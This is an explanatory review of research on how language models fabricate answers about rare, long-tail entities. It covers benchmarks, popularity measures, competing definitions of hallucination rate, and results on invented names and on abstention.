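# Language model hallucination on long-tail entities and rare facts

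## What are long-tail entities, and how is fabrication about them measured?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, make more factual errors about subjects that their training text seldom mentions, such as a minor river, a little-cited scholar or the sound editor of an obscure film. Researchers call these subjects long-tail entities. An entity is the particular person, place, organisation, work or event that a question is about. The name "long-tail" comes from the shape of a graph that plots entities from most to least popular. The line is very high for a few entities at the left, then runs close to zero for a very long way, forming the tail.

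A language model asked for Albert Einstein's birthday will almost certainly answer 14 March, a date that many texts repeat. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

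A model can respond to a question like this by giving the right date, giving a wrong one, or abstaining, which means declining to answer or saying that it does not know. The three wrong dates are fabrications, meaning specific false answers given as fact when the model could have said that it did not know. Most of the literature calls this hallucination, though definitions of that word vary. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) reserves it for output that conflicts with the model's training data or the user's input. If a model whose training data end in September 2023 names Tokyo as host of the latest Summer Olympics, *HalluLens* counts the answer as out of date, not as a hallucination.

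Some graders also allow for near misses. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of 6,000 difficult factual questions, includes a question that asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. An answer of "24.8" counts as correct, "25" as partly correct and "28.0" as wrong.

### How a model is trained

Whether a model answers or abstains depends heavily on its training, which has two stages. In pretraining, the developer has the model predict each token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text from the tokens before it. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI's plain-language article about the research by Kalai and colleagues, emphasizes that this text has no true-or-false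 labels and gives the model only examples of fluent language.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text. Given a question, a base model may answer it, but it may also write more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect prompts and good replies, written by people or other models, and train the model to predict those replies. The model is still trained to predict the next word, but on a much smaller and more selective set of text.

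In preference optimisation, developers collect two or more replies to the same prompt, with a judgement of which is better, and training makes the better reply more probable relative to the worse one. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, and a scoring procedure gives each complete reply (a rollout) a number (the reward). Training then makes high-reward replies more likely. The reward can come from comparing the reply with a known answer, or from a second model trained to predict human preferences.

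This training starts from prompts that the developer chooses, and the mix of questions and tasks among them is called the prompt distribution. The mix matters for rare facts because only replies that the model produces in training receive a reward. If the mix holds ten thousand coding tasks and five questions about minor rivers, the rewards directly affect the model's answers to only those five river questions. Its behaviour on every other minor river depends on how well the training generalises.

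### Head, torso and tail

Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) note in their survey, *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, that long-tail knowledge has no single agreed definition. They use the term broadly enough to include dialects, specialist practices and events after a model's training cutoff. *Head-to-Tail* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of about 18,000 questions, uses a more exact procedure for entities. It sorts all the entities of one kind from most to least popular and keeps a running total of their popularity scores. The head ends where the running total reaches one third of the sum of all scores, the torso ends at two thirds, and the remaining entities are the tail.

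The paper's worked example has twelve entities whose scores add up to 24. The first has a score of 8, the second 4, the next two 2 each, and the remaining eight 1 each. Each group accounts for a third of the total, or 8, so the first entity is the head, the next three are the torso, and the last eight are the tail.

The split is far more lopsided in real data. Sun and colleagues ranked the titles in IMDb, the film and television database, by number of user votes. The head contained 767 titles, the torso 4,113, and the tail 7,536,482, or 99.94% of the total. Tail titles still received about a third of the votes. If people asked about titles in proportion to their votes, which is only a guess, about a third of their questions would concern the tail.

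Tail entities need not be obscure in the everyday sense. *The Chronicles of RIDIC* (Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues, 2026) applied the same cuts to Wikipedia page views for rivers, natural disasters and car models. Of 40,914 rivers with an English Wikipedia page, 81 drew a third of the year's views. The paper's tail entities include the River Yare in England and the Renault Avantime, which many people know something about.

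Other researchers define the tail differently. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) compares the top and bottom fifths of facts, ranked by visits to the Wikipedia pages that state them. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (He, He and colleagues, 2025) uses the absolute number of times an entity is mentioned in a training corpus. Its lowest band is up to 1,000 mentions, and its threshold for a frequent entity is 100,000. About two thirds of the named entities counted had fewer than 1,000 mentions. Results about "the tail" in different papers may therefore concern rather different entities.

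### Measures of popularity

How accurately a model answers questions about an entity presumably depends on how often its training text mentioned that entity. Most developers do not publish that text, so researchers use proxies. The most common is the number of views of the entity's Wikipedia page. Other researchers count mentions in a large open corpus, links to the entity's Wikipedia page, or statements about it in Wikidata, the database of structured facts that accompanies Wikipedia. Sun and colleagues used citation counts for scholarly articles and journals.

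These proxies measure different things. Page views reflect public curiosity, and citations reflect the interest of other scholars. Wikidata statements depend partly on who uploaded what. Wikidata lists more than 400,000 rivers, fewer than a tenth of them with a Wikipedia page, and Braslavski and colleagues suspect mass imports from an outside database. In *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared three proxies over 35,868 entities and found rank correlations between 0.24 and 0.35. (A rank correlation is 1 when two measures put the entities in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated.) ESPN, the American sports broadcaster, had at least 15 facts pointing to it in their graph of facts but appeared only once in their sample of Wikipedia text. He and colleagues found a similarly weak correlation, 0.26, between counts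 in Wikidata and counts in Dolma, an open training corpus.

Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, could compare page views with actual exposure because the developers of the OLMo models publish their training data. They indexed all 7.4 trillion tokens and counted mentions of 2,000 entities, taking the 200 most mentioned and the 200 least mentioned from a random sample of each of five types. Page views and mentions had an average rank correlation of 0.76 across all 2,000 entities, but only 0.10 among the least mentioned, and practically zero for people and places in that group. Part of that drop is statistical, because correlations shrink when only one end of the sample is considered, and leaving out the middle inflates the overall figure. But the correlation among the most mentioned entities, which are also only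 one end of the sample, was still 0.41. Page views seem adequate for separating famous entities from obscure ones, but nearly useless for ranking the obscure ones.

Counting mentions is also difficult because different entities can share a name. English Wikipedia has eight Colorado Rivers, and Braslavski and colleagues found that shared names become more common further down the tail. Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, point out that one entity can also be referred to in several ways. A text about the Buffalo Bills, an American football team, may call them "The Bills" or just "the team", and a search for the full name misses both. They built a corpus in which software had linked each mention to the entity it refers to, so that they could also count the passages where the subject of a question and its answer occur together. That count tracks accuracy better than page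 views do, perhaps because a well-known entity can have little-known facts. For example, in tests by Sun and colleagues, GPT-4 named Balliol as the sister college of Trinity College, Oxford, when the right answer is Churchill College, Cambridge.

### Three rates with one name

Graders sort the replies into correct, wrong and abstained, and there are at least three ways to turn the counts into a rate. Suppose a model is asked 100 questions, answers 60 correctly and 20 incorrectly, and abstains on 20.

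The wrong-answer rate divides the wrong answers by all questions, which gives 20 out of 100, or 20%. It measures how often a user who asks a question will get a false answer. The error rate when answering leaves out the abstentions, so it is 20 out of the 80 questions answered, or 25%. A user can use it to judge how far to distrust an answer the model has given. The guess rate leaves out the correct answers instead, so it is 20 out of the remaining 40 questions, or 50%. It measures how often the model gives a false answer, rather than abstaining, when it does not give the right one.

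Now suppose the same model faces 100 questions about rarer entities and gives 10 correct answers, 20 wrong ones and 70 abstentions. The wrong-answer rate is still 20%, but the error rate when answering has risen from 25% to 67%, and the guess rate has fallen from 50% to 22%. Depending on the metric, someone could report that fabrication gets worse in the tail, that it gets better, or that rarity makes no difference.

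The table adds two OpenAI models, with the counts that OpenAI published for SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions.

| Set of questions | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong-answer rate | Error rate when answering | Guess rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, first set | 60 | 20 | 20 | 20% | 25% | 50% |
| Invented, rarer entities | 10 | 20 | 70 | 20% | 67% | 22% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini, SimpleQA | 22% | 26% | 52% | 26% | 54% | 33% |
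| o4-mini, SimpleQA | 24% | 75% | 1% | 75% | 76% | 99% |

The two OpenAI models answer about the same number of questions correctly, but o4-mini hardly ever abstains, so it does worse on every rate. The size of the gap depends on which rate is used. It is 22 percentage points for the error rate when answering and 66 for the guess rate.

Papers call each of these three quantities the "hallucination rate". Sun and colleagues use the term for the share of all questions answered wrongly, counting partly wrong answers as wrong, and OpenAI's article does much the same. In *HalluLens*, Bang and colleagues divide wrong answers by the number of questions the model did not refuse. *Lost in Diffusion* (2026) uses their protocol and calls that figure simply the hallucination rate. Jackson and colleagues use the term for the guess rate, with partly correct answers added to the denominator. *MedMemoryBench*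 (2026), a test of memory in healthcare assistants, also uses it for the guess rate but has no separate class for partly correct answers.

The hallucination rate reported by Jackson and colleagues is the share of wrong answers among only the questions a model did not answer correctly. GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, had a rate of 81%. It answered 39% of the questions correctly, so the 81% applies to the other 61%, and the model was wrong on about 49% of all questions. Claude 4.5 Haiku was more cautious, with a hallucination rate of 26%, among the lowest in their late-2025 comparison. But it answered just 16% of all questions correctly and about 22% incorrectly, so the answers it gave were more often wrong than right.

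All three rates also depend on whether the model is told it may abstain. Sun and colleagues told each model to say "unsure" if it did not know the answer, and gave it an example in which "unsure" was the reply to a question about the capital of Wernythedia, a country that does not exist. When they removed that option for ChatGPT on 150 questions, its wrong-answer rate rose by 13 percentage points.

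## How steeply does accuracy fall as entities become rarer?

Nearly every study that compares accuracy with popularity finds that models do worse on rarer entities. The drop ranges from a few percentage points to more than 80. Its size seems to depend mostly on how obscure the rarest entities in the sample are and on whether the task specifies which facts the model must state.

### Early studies

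In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) compared accuracy directly with training text. They ran software over 2.1 terabytes of text from five collections to record which entities each document mentions. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", for example, they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. They called these documents relevant, but when they read one for each of 300 trivia questions, only 33% contained the answer and another 27% contained something useful.

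Even this rough count predicted accuracy well. BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of trivia questions correctly when its training data held about ten relevant documents, and more than 55% when it held about 10,000. That is a gain of roughly ten percentage points for every tenfold increase in relevant documents. Counts of documents that mention only Dante, or only Florence, predicted accuracy less well, and neither correlated with accuracy among questions with fewer than five relevant documents.

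A correlation could have some other cause, so Kandpal and colleagues ran an experiment. They trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on C4, a large collection of web pages. They then sampled 100 trivia questions from each tenfold band of document counts, deleted every document relevant to those questions, and trained a second model on what was left. The second model did much worse on questions that originally had many relevant documents. The two models differed little on questions that originally had few, because the first model had mostly got those wrong too. The deletions removed about 30% of C4, which also shortened the second model's training and made it slightly worse overall. But both models answered the same questions, so the experiment is good evidence that much of the accuracy comes from the documents themselves.

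Accuracy on rare entities improved only slowly with model size. Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated from BLOOM models of different sizes and estimated that competitive accuracy on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents might take a quadrillion parameters, more than 5,000 times as many as BLOOM-176B has. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2023) similarly found that larger models improved mainly on popular entities and gained little on rare ones. They used PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions, and measured popularity by Wikipedia page views.

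Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) tested biographies instead of short answers. Their method, *FActScore*, splits a biography into single statements and checks each one against Wikipedia. They applied it to model-written biographies of 183 people of varying popularity and found that models made more errors about the less popular people. Most later tests of long answers use some version of this method.

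*WILDHALLUCINATIONS* (Zhao, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) took 7,919 entities from real conversations between users and chatbots, whereas the studies above took theirs from quizzes, search logs and databases. The entities range from Nigeria to the Jeyam Driving School, and 52% had no Wikipedia page. The researchers asked 15 models for a paragraph about each entity and used software to check the statements against web pages. On their stricter score, which credited a reply only if every statement in it was correct, all eight models in a closer comparison did worse on entities without a Wikipedia page.

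Zhao and colleagues also estimated rarity by using a small language model to measure how improbable each name was. Models without web search scored markedly lower on entities with more improbable names. Some of this drop may come from models declining to answer, because the stricter score counts an abstention as zero. Claude 3 Opus, which had one of the two largest drops, abstained on about 16% of entities.

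### Rivers, disasters and cars

Braslavski and colleagues tested a newer model, GPT-5, and two small open ones, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They asked each model to describe 3,000 rivers, natural disasters and car models. Software split each reply into single statements, usually 25 to 30, and compared each statement with the entity's Wikipedia article.

The article supported 74–88% of GPT-5's statements about head entities, depending on the domain, and 50–63% of those about tail entities. For the small models, the supported share fell further in relative terms, from 53–74% for head entities to 25–43% for tail entities. In every domain and for every model, the share for torso entities was between those for head and tail entities.

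Part of this gap could come from the checking, because obscure entities tend to have short articles that may not contain the evidence for a true statement. When Braslavski and colleagues added Wikipedia search results to the evidence, GPT-5's gap between head and tail shrank from 24 percentage points to 13 for rivers, from 25 to 14 for disasters, and from 14 to 8 for cars. Most of the shrinkage came from lower scores in the head, probably because less relevant passages displaced better ones. Tail scores changed by four points at most, so these results don't show that half of the original gap was an artefact.

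Braslavski and colleagues compared the river lengths in the models' replies with those in Wikidata, a check that does not depend on how long an article is. Qwen's average error was 3% for head rivers and 80% for tail rivers, and Llama's was 7% and 63%. GPT-5 did much better than both in the tail, with average errors of 10% in the head, 4% in the torso and 17% in the tail. Mistakes in Wikidata inflate some of these averages (it gave the Chicago River a length of 1.6 miles, where Wikipedia had 156). GPT-5's typical error about doubled from head to tail, from 51 to 99 km, even though the less popular rivers are generally shorter.

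### The authors of research papers

Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026), in *Dreaming Up Authors*, covered a much wider range of popularity. They sampled 9,108 research papers from eight scientific fields and 13 citation bands, the lowest 0 to 2 and the highest 4,097 or more. They gave GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each paper's title and year and asked for its authors.

Their main error rate counts omitted authors as well as invented ones. If a paper has four authors and the model lists three people, two of them correctly, the two lists contain five different names. Three of the five are mistakes (one invented author and two omitted ones), so the error rate is 60%, even though only a third of the names the model gave are fabricated.

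For papers with at most two citations, the error exceeded 98% for all three models. For the most cited papers it was 36% for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, and 17% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The share of fabricated names among those given followed the same trend, so omissions do not explain the pattern. But the prompt offered no way to abstain, so these error rates apply to models that have to answer. The models also gave too many names when the true list was short. For papers with a single author, they listed 2.5 people on average, of whom 2.3 were fabricated.

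Zhong and colleagues adjusted for field, year, number of authors and title length, and found that each doubling of citations cut the odds of an error by about 35%. Starting from an error rate of 98%, or odds of 49 to 1, ten doublings (about a thousand times as many citations) would bring the odds down to roughly 0.66 to 1, an error rate of 40%. The error rate therefore falls gradually over a very wide range of citation counts, and most papers are near the low end of that range, where errors are most common. Of the 1.9 million papers from which the sample was drawn, 37% had at most two citations, and the median was seven. Only 686, or about one in 2,800, had more than 2,048 citations.

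These results fit the older finding that better models improve mostly on popular entities. Claude Sonnet 4.5 beat GPT-4o by 19 percentage points on the most cited papers and by less than two on the least cited. For rivers, disasters and cars, however, GPT-5's lead over Llama-3-8B was larger in the tail than in the head (for rivers, 25 points against 16). The results probably differ because the studies define rarity differently. Braslavski and colleagues excluded entities with very short Wikipedia articles, so even their tail entities have a fair amount written about them. A paper with one citation may appear in hardly any text apart from its own. Better models seem to have learned a good deal about moderately obscure entities, but all three models that Zhong and colleagues tested did poorly on the most obscure papers.

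### When the model chooses the facts

*Beyond Questions* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2026) found that accuracy falls much less steeply. Its benchmark, BeQu, asks a model to list every fact it knows about an entity, or to return an empty list if it does not know the entity. The paper reports precision, the share of listed facts that reference texts support, and recall, the share of facts in the reference texts that the list covers.

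The popularity experiment divided 600 entities into three equal groups by the number of Wikidata statements about each: fewer than 20, 20 to 49, and 50 or more. GPT-5.4's recall rose from 24% in the least popular group to 39% in the most popular. Its precision, from the least to the most popular group, was 76%, 75% and 79%. With 1,000 sampled facts per group, each of these figures could be off by about three points by chance, so precision may not have changed. DeepSeek V3.2's recall and precision both rose; its precision was 51%, 51% and 63%.

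GPT-5.4 therefore gave a smaller share of the known facts about less popular entities, but its statements about them were about as reliable as those about popular ones. Low recall does not necessarily mean the model lacks the knowledge, since returning an empty list lowers recall without affecting precision. In a separate test on 100 people, GPT-5.4 returned an empty list for 32 of them, which Giordano and Razniewski suspect is an effect of safety training.

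The table compares the least and most popular groups in each study. For the research papers, it gives 100% minus the error rate.

| Study | Model | What the score measures | Least popular | Most popular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kandpal and colleagues | BLOOM-176B | Trivia questions answered correctly, at about 10 and about 10,000 relevant documents | 25% | over 55% |
| Braslavski and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | Supported statements about rivers | 25% | 58% |
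| Braslavski and colleagues | GPT-5 | Supported statements about rivers | 50% | 74% |
| Zhong and colleagues | GPT-4o | Agreement with the true list of authors | under 2% | 64% |
| Zhong and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Agreement with the true list of authors | under 2% | 83% |
| Giordano and Razniewski | GPT-5.4 | Precision | 76% | 79% |
| Giordano and Razniewski | GPT-5.4 | Recall | 24% | 39% |

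The percentages are not directly comparable, but their order makes sense. A model asked for a paper's authors cannot choose which fact to give, and the sample includes papers that barely appear on the web. When Zhong and colleagues searched an open training corpus of 6.1 trillion tokens for each paper's title together with its first author, the average count in the lowest citation bands was close to zero. A model writing freely about a river can fill part of its reply with safe statements, such as which country the river is in. BeQu allows the same freedom and leaves out the most obscure entities, since every entity in it has a Wikipedia article of at least 2,000 characters and at least ten statements in Wikidata.

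### Other explanations for the drop

Vague or badly written questions are unlikely to explain why models do worse on rare entities. Kandpal and colleagues tested this with Natural Questions, a collection of real web searches that five people had each answered with the relevant text in front of them. They compared each person's answer with those of the other four. People agreed most on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, where models are least accurate. This does not show that the facts are equally easy to remember, because the people could read the answers. The retraining experiment is stronger evidence on that point, since it changed the training text and kept the questions fixed.

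Accuracy also depends on the kind of fact. Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *KGHaluBench*, point out that an album's artist is often better documented than its record label, so they estimate the difficulty of each kind of question separately from the popularity of the entity. A test that asked about record labels more often for obscure albums would exaggerate the effect of popularity. The authorship study avoids this problem because it asks the same question about every paper.

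Shared names are a more awkward confound. A model asked about the Colorado River in Argentina may accurately describe the one in the United States, and a checker will mark most of the description wrong. Robertson and colleagues reduced this risk by adding a detail to the name, as in "Robin Williams (1951–2014)", and Zhao and colleagues removed names with several meanings. The data of Braslavski and colleagues contain 3,293 cases of shared names among rivers, but only 194 among disasters and 169 among cars. If shared names caused most of the drop in accuracy, the drop should be far steeper for rivers than for disasters, but GPT-5's scores fell by about the same amount in both.

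Zhao and colleagues read a sample of the statements that their automatic checker had marked as unsupported and found that between 19% and 26% were not mistakes. They did not report whether this share was higher for rare entities, but it could well be, since there is less text to check those statements against. The exact slopes for long answers are therefore less certain than the direction. The authorship results do not have this weakness, because every paper lists all its authors.

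### Results that do not fit

Three recent results seem to contradict the pattern. One involves SNOMED CT, a standard medical vocabulary in which every clinical concept has a numeric code. In *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 phrases from hospital discharge summaries and asked for the matching codes. The models gave nonexistent codes slightly more often for rarer concepts, but the correlation between how common a concept was and how often they did so was negligible (−0.039).

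Both the task and the proxy help to explain this. The correlation covers only nonexistent codes, which were a minority of the errors. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the right code 45% of the time, a real code for the wrong concept 41% of the time, and a nonexistent code 14% of the time. As a proxy for how common a concept was, Born and colleagues counted it in 100,000 discharge summaries. But a concept can come up in hospital notes every day while its code number is rare in the text that models learn from. The phrases that drew the most nonexistent codes were abbreviations from routine blood tests, such as MCV and RDW.

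Born and colleagues also used Pearson's coefficient, which measures how well a straight line fits the data. When a few concepts are very common and thousands are rare, it can miss a relationship that follows the logarithm of frequency, as the one in the trivia questions does. The result is useful evidence about medical coding, but weak evidence about whether models know less about rare things.

Llama 4 Scout's accuracy in BeQu barely changed with popularity. Its precision was 51%, 53% and 54% from the least to the most popular group, and its recall stayed between 6% and 8%. BeQu measures popularity by the number of Wikidata statements, which is only a loose guide to how often training text mentions an entity. That may partly explain Scout's result, but it cannot fully explain it, because DeepSeek V3.2's precision rose by 12 points on the same entities. Scout also doesn't seem to have maintained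 its precision in the least popular group by being cautious. When Giordano and Razniewski made up 100 entities, Scout listed facts about 91 of them, compared with 22 for GPT-5.4.

Llama 4 Scout's flatter results may come from how Giordano and Razniewski chose the entities. They used Scout to rate how informative and suitable each candidate was, and dropped the ones with low ratings. If Scout gave higher ratings to obscure entities it had some information about, the selection would flatten its own results more than those of other models. Nobody has tested this by repeating the experiment with a different model doing the selection, so Scout could still be a real exception. Either way, nearly half of what it generated about even the most popular entities had no support in the reference texts.

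*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tests whether fame misleads a model, using 2,925 questions that each describe a scientist and offer two names. The description fits both scientists until a final fact rules one out. In one example, the candidates are Albert Einstein and Edward Witten, and the final fact is that the person never won the Nobel Prize in Physics. The answer is Witten, but a model that preferred famous names would choose Einstein.

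Models chose the wrong scientist less often when that scientist was the more famous of the two candidates. This held in all eight combinations of model and reasoning setting. GPT-5.2 at its high reasoning setting chose wrongly in 8% of those cases and in 14% of the others. Errors were also less common when either candidate was among the most famous 1% of scientists. Hu and colleagues measured fame by combining Wikipedia page views, article length and number of external links.

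The results fit rather well with the claim that models know more about popular entities. They would be a counterexample only to the claim that popularity draws models towards famous answers. The quickest way to answer the example is to know that Einstein won the prize, and models are more likely to know such facts about famous people. Hu and colleagues also asked about each candidate separately. When a model got exactly one of the two facts right, it chose the wrong scientist more often if the fact it had missed was about that scientist.

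## Do models invent more about rare entities, or only know less?

When a model lacks a fact, it can give a false answer or abstain, and its accuracy is equally low either way. Lower accuracy on rare entities therefore does not by itself mean more fabrication. Several of the accuracy studies cannot separate the two cases, because they gave the model no way to abstain or scored an abstention as zero. *Head-to-Tail*, by Sun and colleagues, separates them by letting every model reply "unsure" and counting those replies separately.

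### When models can say "unsure"

The *Head-to-Tail* results are from 2023. GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, show the contrast best. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published percentages.

| Model and entities | Correct | Wrong | Unsure | Error rate when answering | Guess rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, head | 40.3% | 23.3% | 36.3% | 37% | 39% |
| GPT-4, torso | 33.4% | 19.7% | 46.9% | 37% | 30% |
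| GPT-4, tail | 19.0% | 15.9% | 65.1% | 46% | 20% |
| Llama 2 70B, head | 16.2% | 30.3% | 53.5% | 65% | 36% |
| Llama 2 70B, torso | 13.2% | 33.0% | 53.8% | 71% | 38% |
| Llama 2 70B, tail | 6.1% | 38.6% | 55.4% | 86% | 41% |

GPT-4 and Llama 2 both gave fewer correct answers about tail entities than about head entities, but only Llama 2 invented more. Per hundred questions, GPT-4 gave 21 fewer correct answers and 7 fewer wrong ones, and answered "unsure" 29 more times. Llama 2 gave 10 fewer correct answers and 8 more wrong ones, and answered "unsure" only 2 more times.

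GPT-4 gave false answers less often about tail entities than about head entities, but when it did answer, its error rate was higher for tail entities (46% against 37%). Its guess rate, however, was lower for them. When GPT-4 failed to give the right answer, it gave a wrong one 20% of the time for tail entities and 39% of the time for head entities. This suggests that it could partly distinguish the questions it couldn't answer correctly, and Sun and colleagues likewise suspected an internal estimate of confidence.

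Llama 2 fabricated more in the tail on all three measures. But its guess rate rose only from 36% to 41%, and it answered "unsure" about as often for famous entities as for obscure ones. Most of the extra fabrication seems to come from more gaps in its knowledge rather than from less caution.

The rates can diverge widely. On questions about films, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 59% for head entities to 11% for tail ones, but its wrong-answer rate was 15% for both. Its error rate when answering therefore rose from 20% to 57%, while its guess rate fell from 36% to 16%. The error rate when answering does not rise in every subject, though. For books, GPT-4's fell from 52% for head entities to 42% for tail ones.

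Sun and colleagues tested 16 models. With all subjects combined, every model had lower accuracy and a higher error rate when answering in the tail than in the head. The wrong-answer rate rose for eleven models and fell for five. Those five were GPT-4, ChatGPT and three small models that answered very few questions correctly. One of the small models, Flan-T5 3B, answered "unsure" or gave no answer to 76% of head questions and 83% of tail questions, and answered only 4% and 1% correctly. A falling wrong-answer rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model has much factual knowledge.

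How often a model says "unsure" also depends on the prompt. The standard prompt included an easy example question about the capital of China. When Sun and colleagues replaced it with an example of the same kind as the test question, ChatGPT's correct answers about tail entities rose from 9.5% to 15.4%, and its wrong answers rose from 10.5% to 20.2%. The new example did not contain the answers, so ChatGPT must already have been able to produce some of them, which makes "unsure" an imperfect measure of what the model doesn't know. Wrong answers about head entities also rose, from 17.2% to 24.7%, so the wrong-answer rate was still lower for tail entities.

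In *HalluLens*, a later paper, Bang and colleagues had a language model write 5,000 questions from Wikipedia pages. They sorted the pages into ten groups by harmonic centrality, a measure of how closely a page is linked to the rest of Wikipedia. Models tended to refuse questions from the less central pages more often, and their answers to those questions were generally less reliable too.

Llama 3.1 405B was an exception. When it answered, its error rate stayed fairly level across the ten groups. This is roughly what one would hope for from a model that has less knowledge of obscure subjects but refuses to answer when it lacks the facts. However, it refused 57% of all questions, even though each had an answer in Wikipedia, which its training text presumably included. It answered 32% correctly and 12% incorrectly. GPT-4o clearly had more knowledge, but it also invented far more answers. It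 answered 53% correctly and 43% incorrectly, and its refusal rate was only 4% and varied little between easy and hard questions.

### Entities that do not exist

A wrong answer about a real entity does not show how the model arrived at it. When asked who wrote the 1996 book *Choke*, GPT-4 named Chuck Palahniuk instead of Stuart Woods. Palahniuk wrote a better-known novel with the same title, so the model seems to have confused two real books. When asked for the profession of Tj Singh, who worked on the film *John Carter*, GPT-4 answered "actor" instead of "visual effects". This looks more like a guess based on what people with film credits often do.

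Fabrication is easier to identify when a model is asked about an invented name. Invented names are the extreme case of rarity, since the training text should not mention them. The model has no facts to recall, so any details it gives are fabricated unless it has switched, without saying so, to a real entity with a similar name.

Bang and colleagues asked 13 models about invented names and measured how often each model treated them as real. The rate ranged from 7% for Llama 3.1 405B to 86% for Mistral 7B, a small open model. GPT-4o averaged 42%. It accepted 66% of names made by recombining the names of real animals, plants, bacteria and medicines, but 19% of names that language models had made up for businesses, events and products. The two sets differ in subject as well as in how the names were made, so the gap doesn't prove that realistic names cause more fabrication.

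Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, built a much larger set of 62,411 invented names (36,901 technical terms and 25,510 entities). They recombined pieces of real names to produce the "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival", the "Battle for Wagner" and a disease called "levamisole dermatitis". They then removed every name that appeared in the Dolma corpus. Some of the remaining names could still be real. A model with web search flagged 4.6% of the 2,260 names they checked as existing, but removing these hardly changed the results.

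A language model judged whether each reply was an abstention, which included doubting that the thing exists, asking for context, or suggesting that the user meant something else. Every other reply counted as a hallucination. Since no answer can be correct here, the wrong-answer rate equals the guess rate, and the error rate when answering is always 100%.

Six open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered questions about all the names. The table gives the share of replies that treated the invented name as real, both averaged across the six models and separately for the models with the highest and lowest overall rates.

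| Type of question | Average of six models | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it exist? | 16% | 46% | 10% |
| When did it happen or originate? | 22% | 77% | 1% |
| Where did it happen or originate? | 29% | 84% | 4% |
| What is it, or what does it mean? | 33% | 87% | 14% |

The models did best when asked directly whether the thing existed. Jung and Gonen infer that models are more likely to fabricate when the question assumes it exists. Five of the six models fit this explanation, since they fabricated more on all three other types of question than on the direct one. Llama 3.1 8B fits less well, because it fabricated less often when asked for a date or place than when asked whether the thing existed.

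This matters because people who read an unfamiliar name will probably ask a chatbot what it means, and few would first ask whether it exists. A model may explain the name even when it has enough information to flag it as possibly made up.

### Larger models and reasoning models

Jung and Gonen tested 23 models, most of them on smaller subsets of the names. Larger models were often worse. When asked where an invented entity was located or took place, the smallest Qwen 3 model, with 1.7 billion parameters, fabricated an answer 33% of the time. The rate fell steadily to 16% at 14 billion parameters, then jumped to 43% at 32 billion. For Llama, the rate was 4% with 8 billion parameters and 36% with 70 billion.

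The Llama models in this comparison differ in release as well as size, because the smaller one is Llama 3.1 and the larger one is Llama 3.3. When Bang and colleagues tested both releases at 70 billion parameters, Llama 3.3 accepted invented names more often than Llama 3.1 (41% against 24%) and refused fewer questions that had real answers (20% against 52%). Some of the apparent effect of size may therefore come from differences in training between the releases.

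Models that write out their reasoning before answering also did badly. At its low reasoning setting, GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, wrongly accepted an invented entity in 5% of replies when asked whether the entity existed, but fabricated an answer in 80% of replies when asked where the entity was. At the medium setting, the fabrication rate for the location question was 68%, but Jung and Gonen counted only completed replies, and the model completed only about half before reaching the length limit. The lower rate could come from the extra reasoning or from which replies finished.

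The comparison also did not test the same model with reasoning turned on and off. It shows that several reasoning models fabricate a lot about invented names, but not that reasoning causes this.

Specialist training had mixed effects. When asked about invented medical terms, MedGemma 4B, a medical version of Gemma, fabricated answers about 47% of the time, compared with 90% for the general model. But a medical version of Mistral did worse than its general counterpart, and a legal version fabricated answers about invented legal terms much more often (90% against 64%). Newer models are not reliably more cautious either. Gemini 3.5 Flash did better than its successor, Gemini 3.6 Flash, on most types of question.

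Counting a reply as an abstention can also hide fabrication. Jung and Gonen read a small sample of 64 replies classed as abstentions and found false information in 11. When asked about an invented "Delta Air train crash", Qwen 3 8B's reply correctly expressed doubt that it was a known event, but then described a 2017 incident in which a train derailment near Atlanta's airport had supposedly grounded a Delta plane.

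### Are invented names a good guide to rare ones?

Invented names are useful for studying rare entities only if models respond to both in similar ways. To test this, Jung and Gonen collected rare real names, which appear at most 15 times in Dolma, and common ones, which appear at least 500 times. They calculated abstention rates for 64 combinations of eight models, four question types, and two categories (terms and entities). The rates for invented names had a correlation of 0.777 with those for rare names, but only 0.306 with those for common names.

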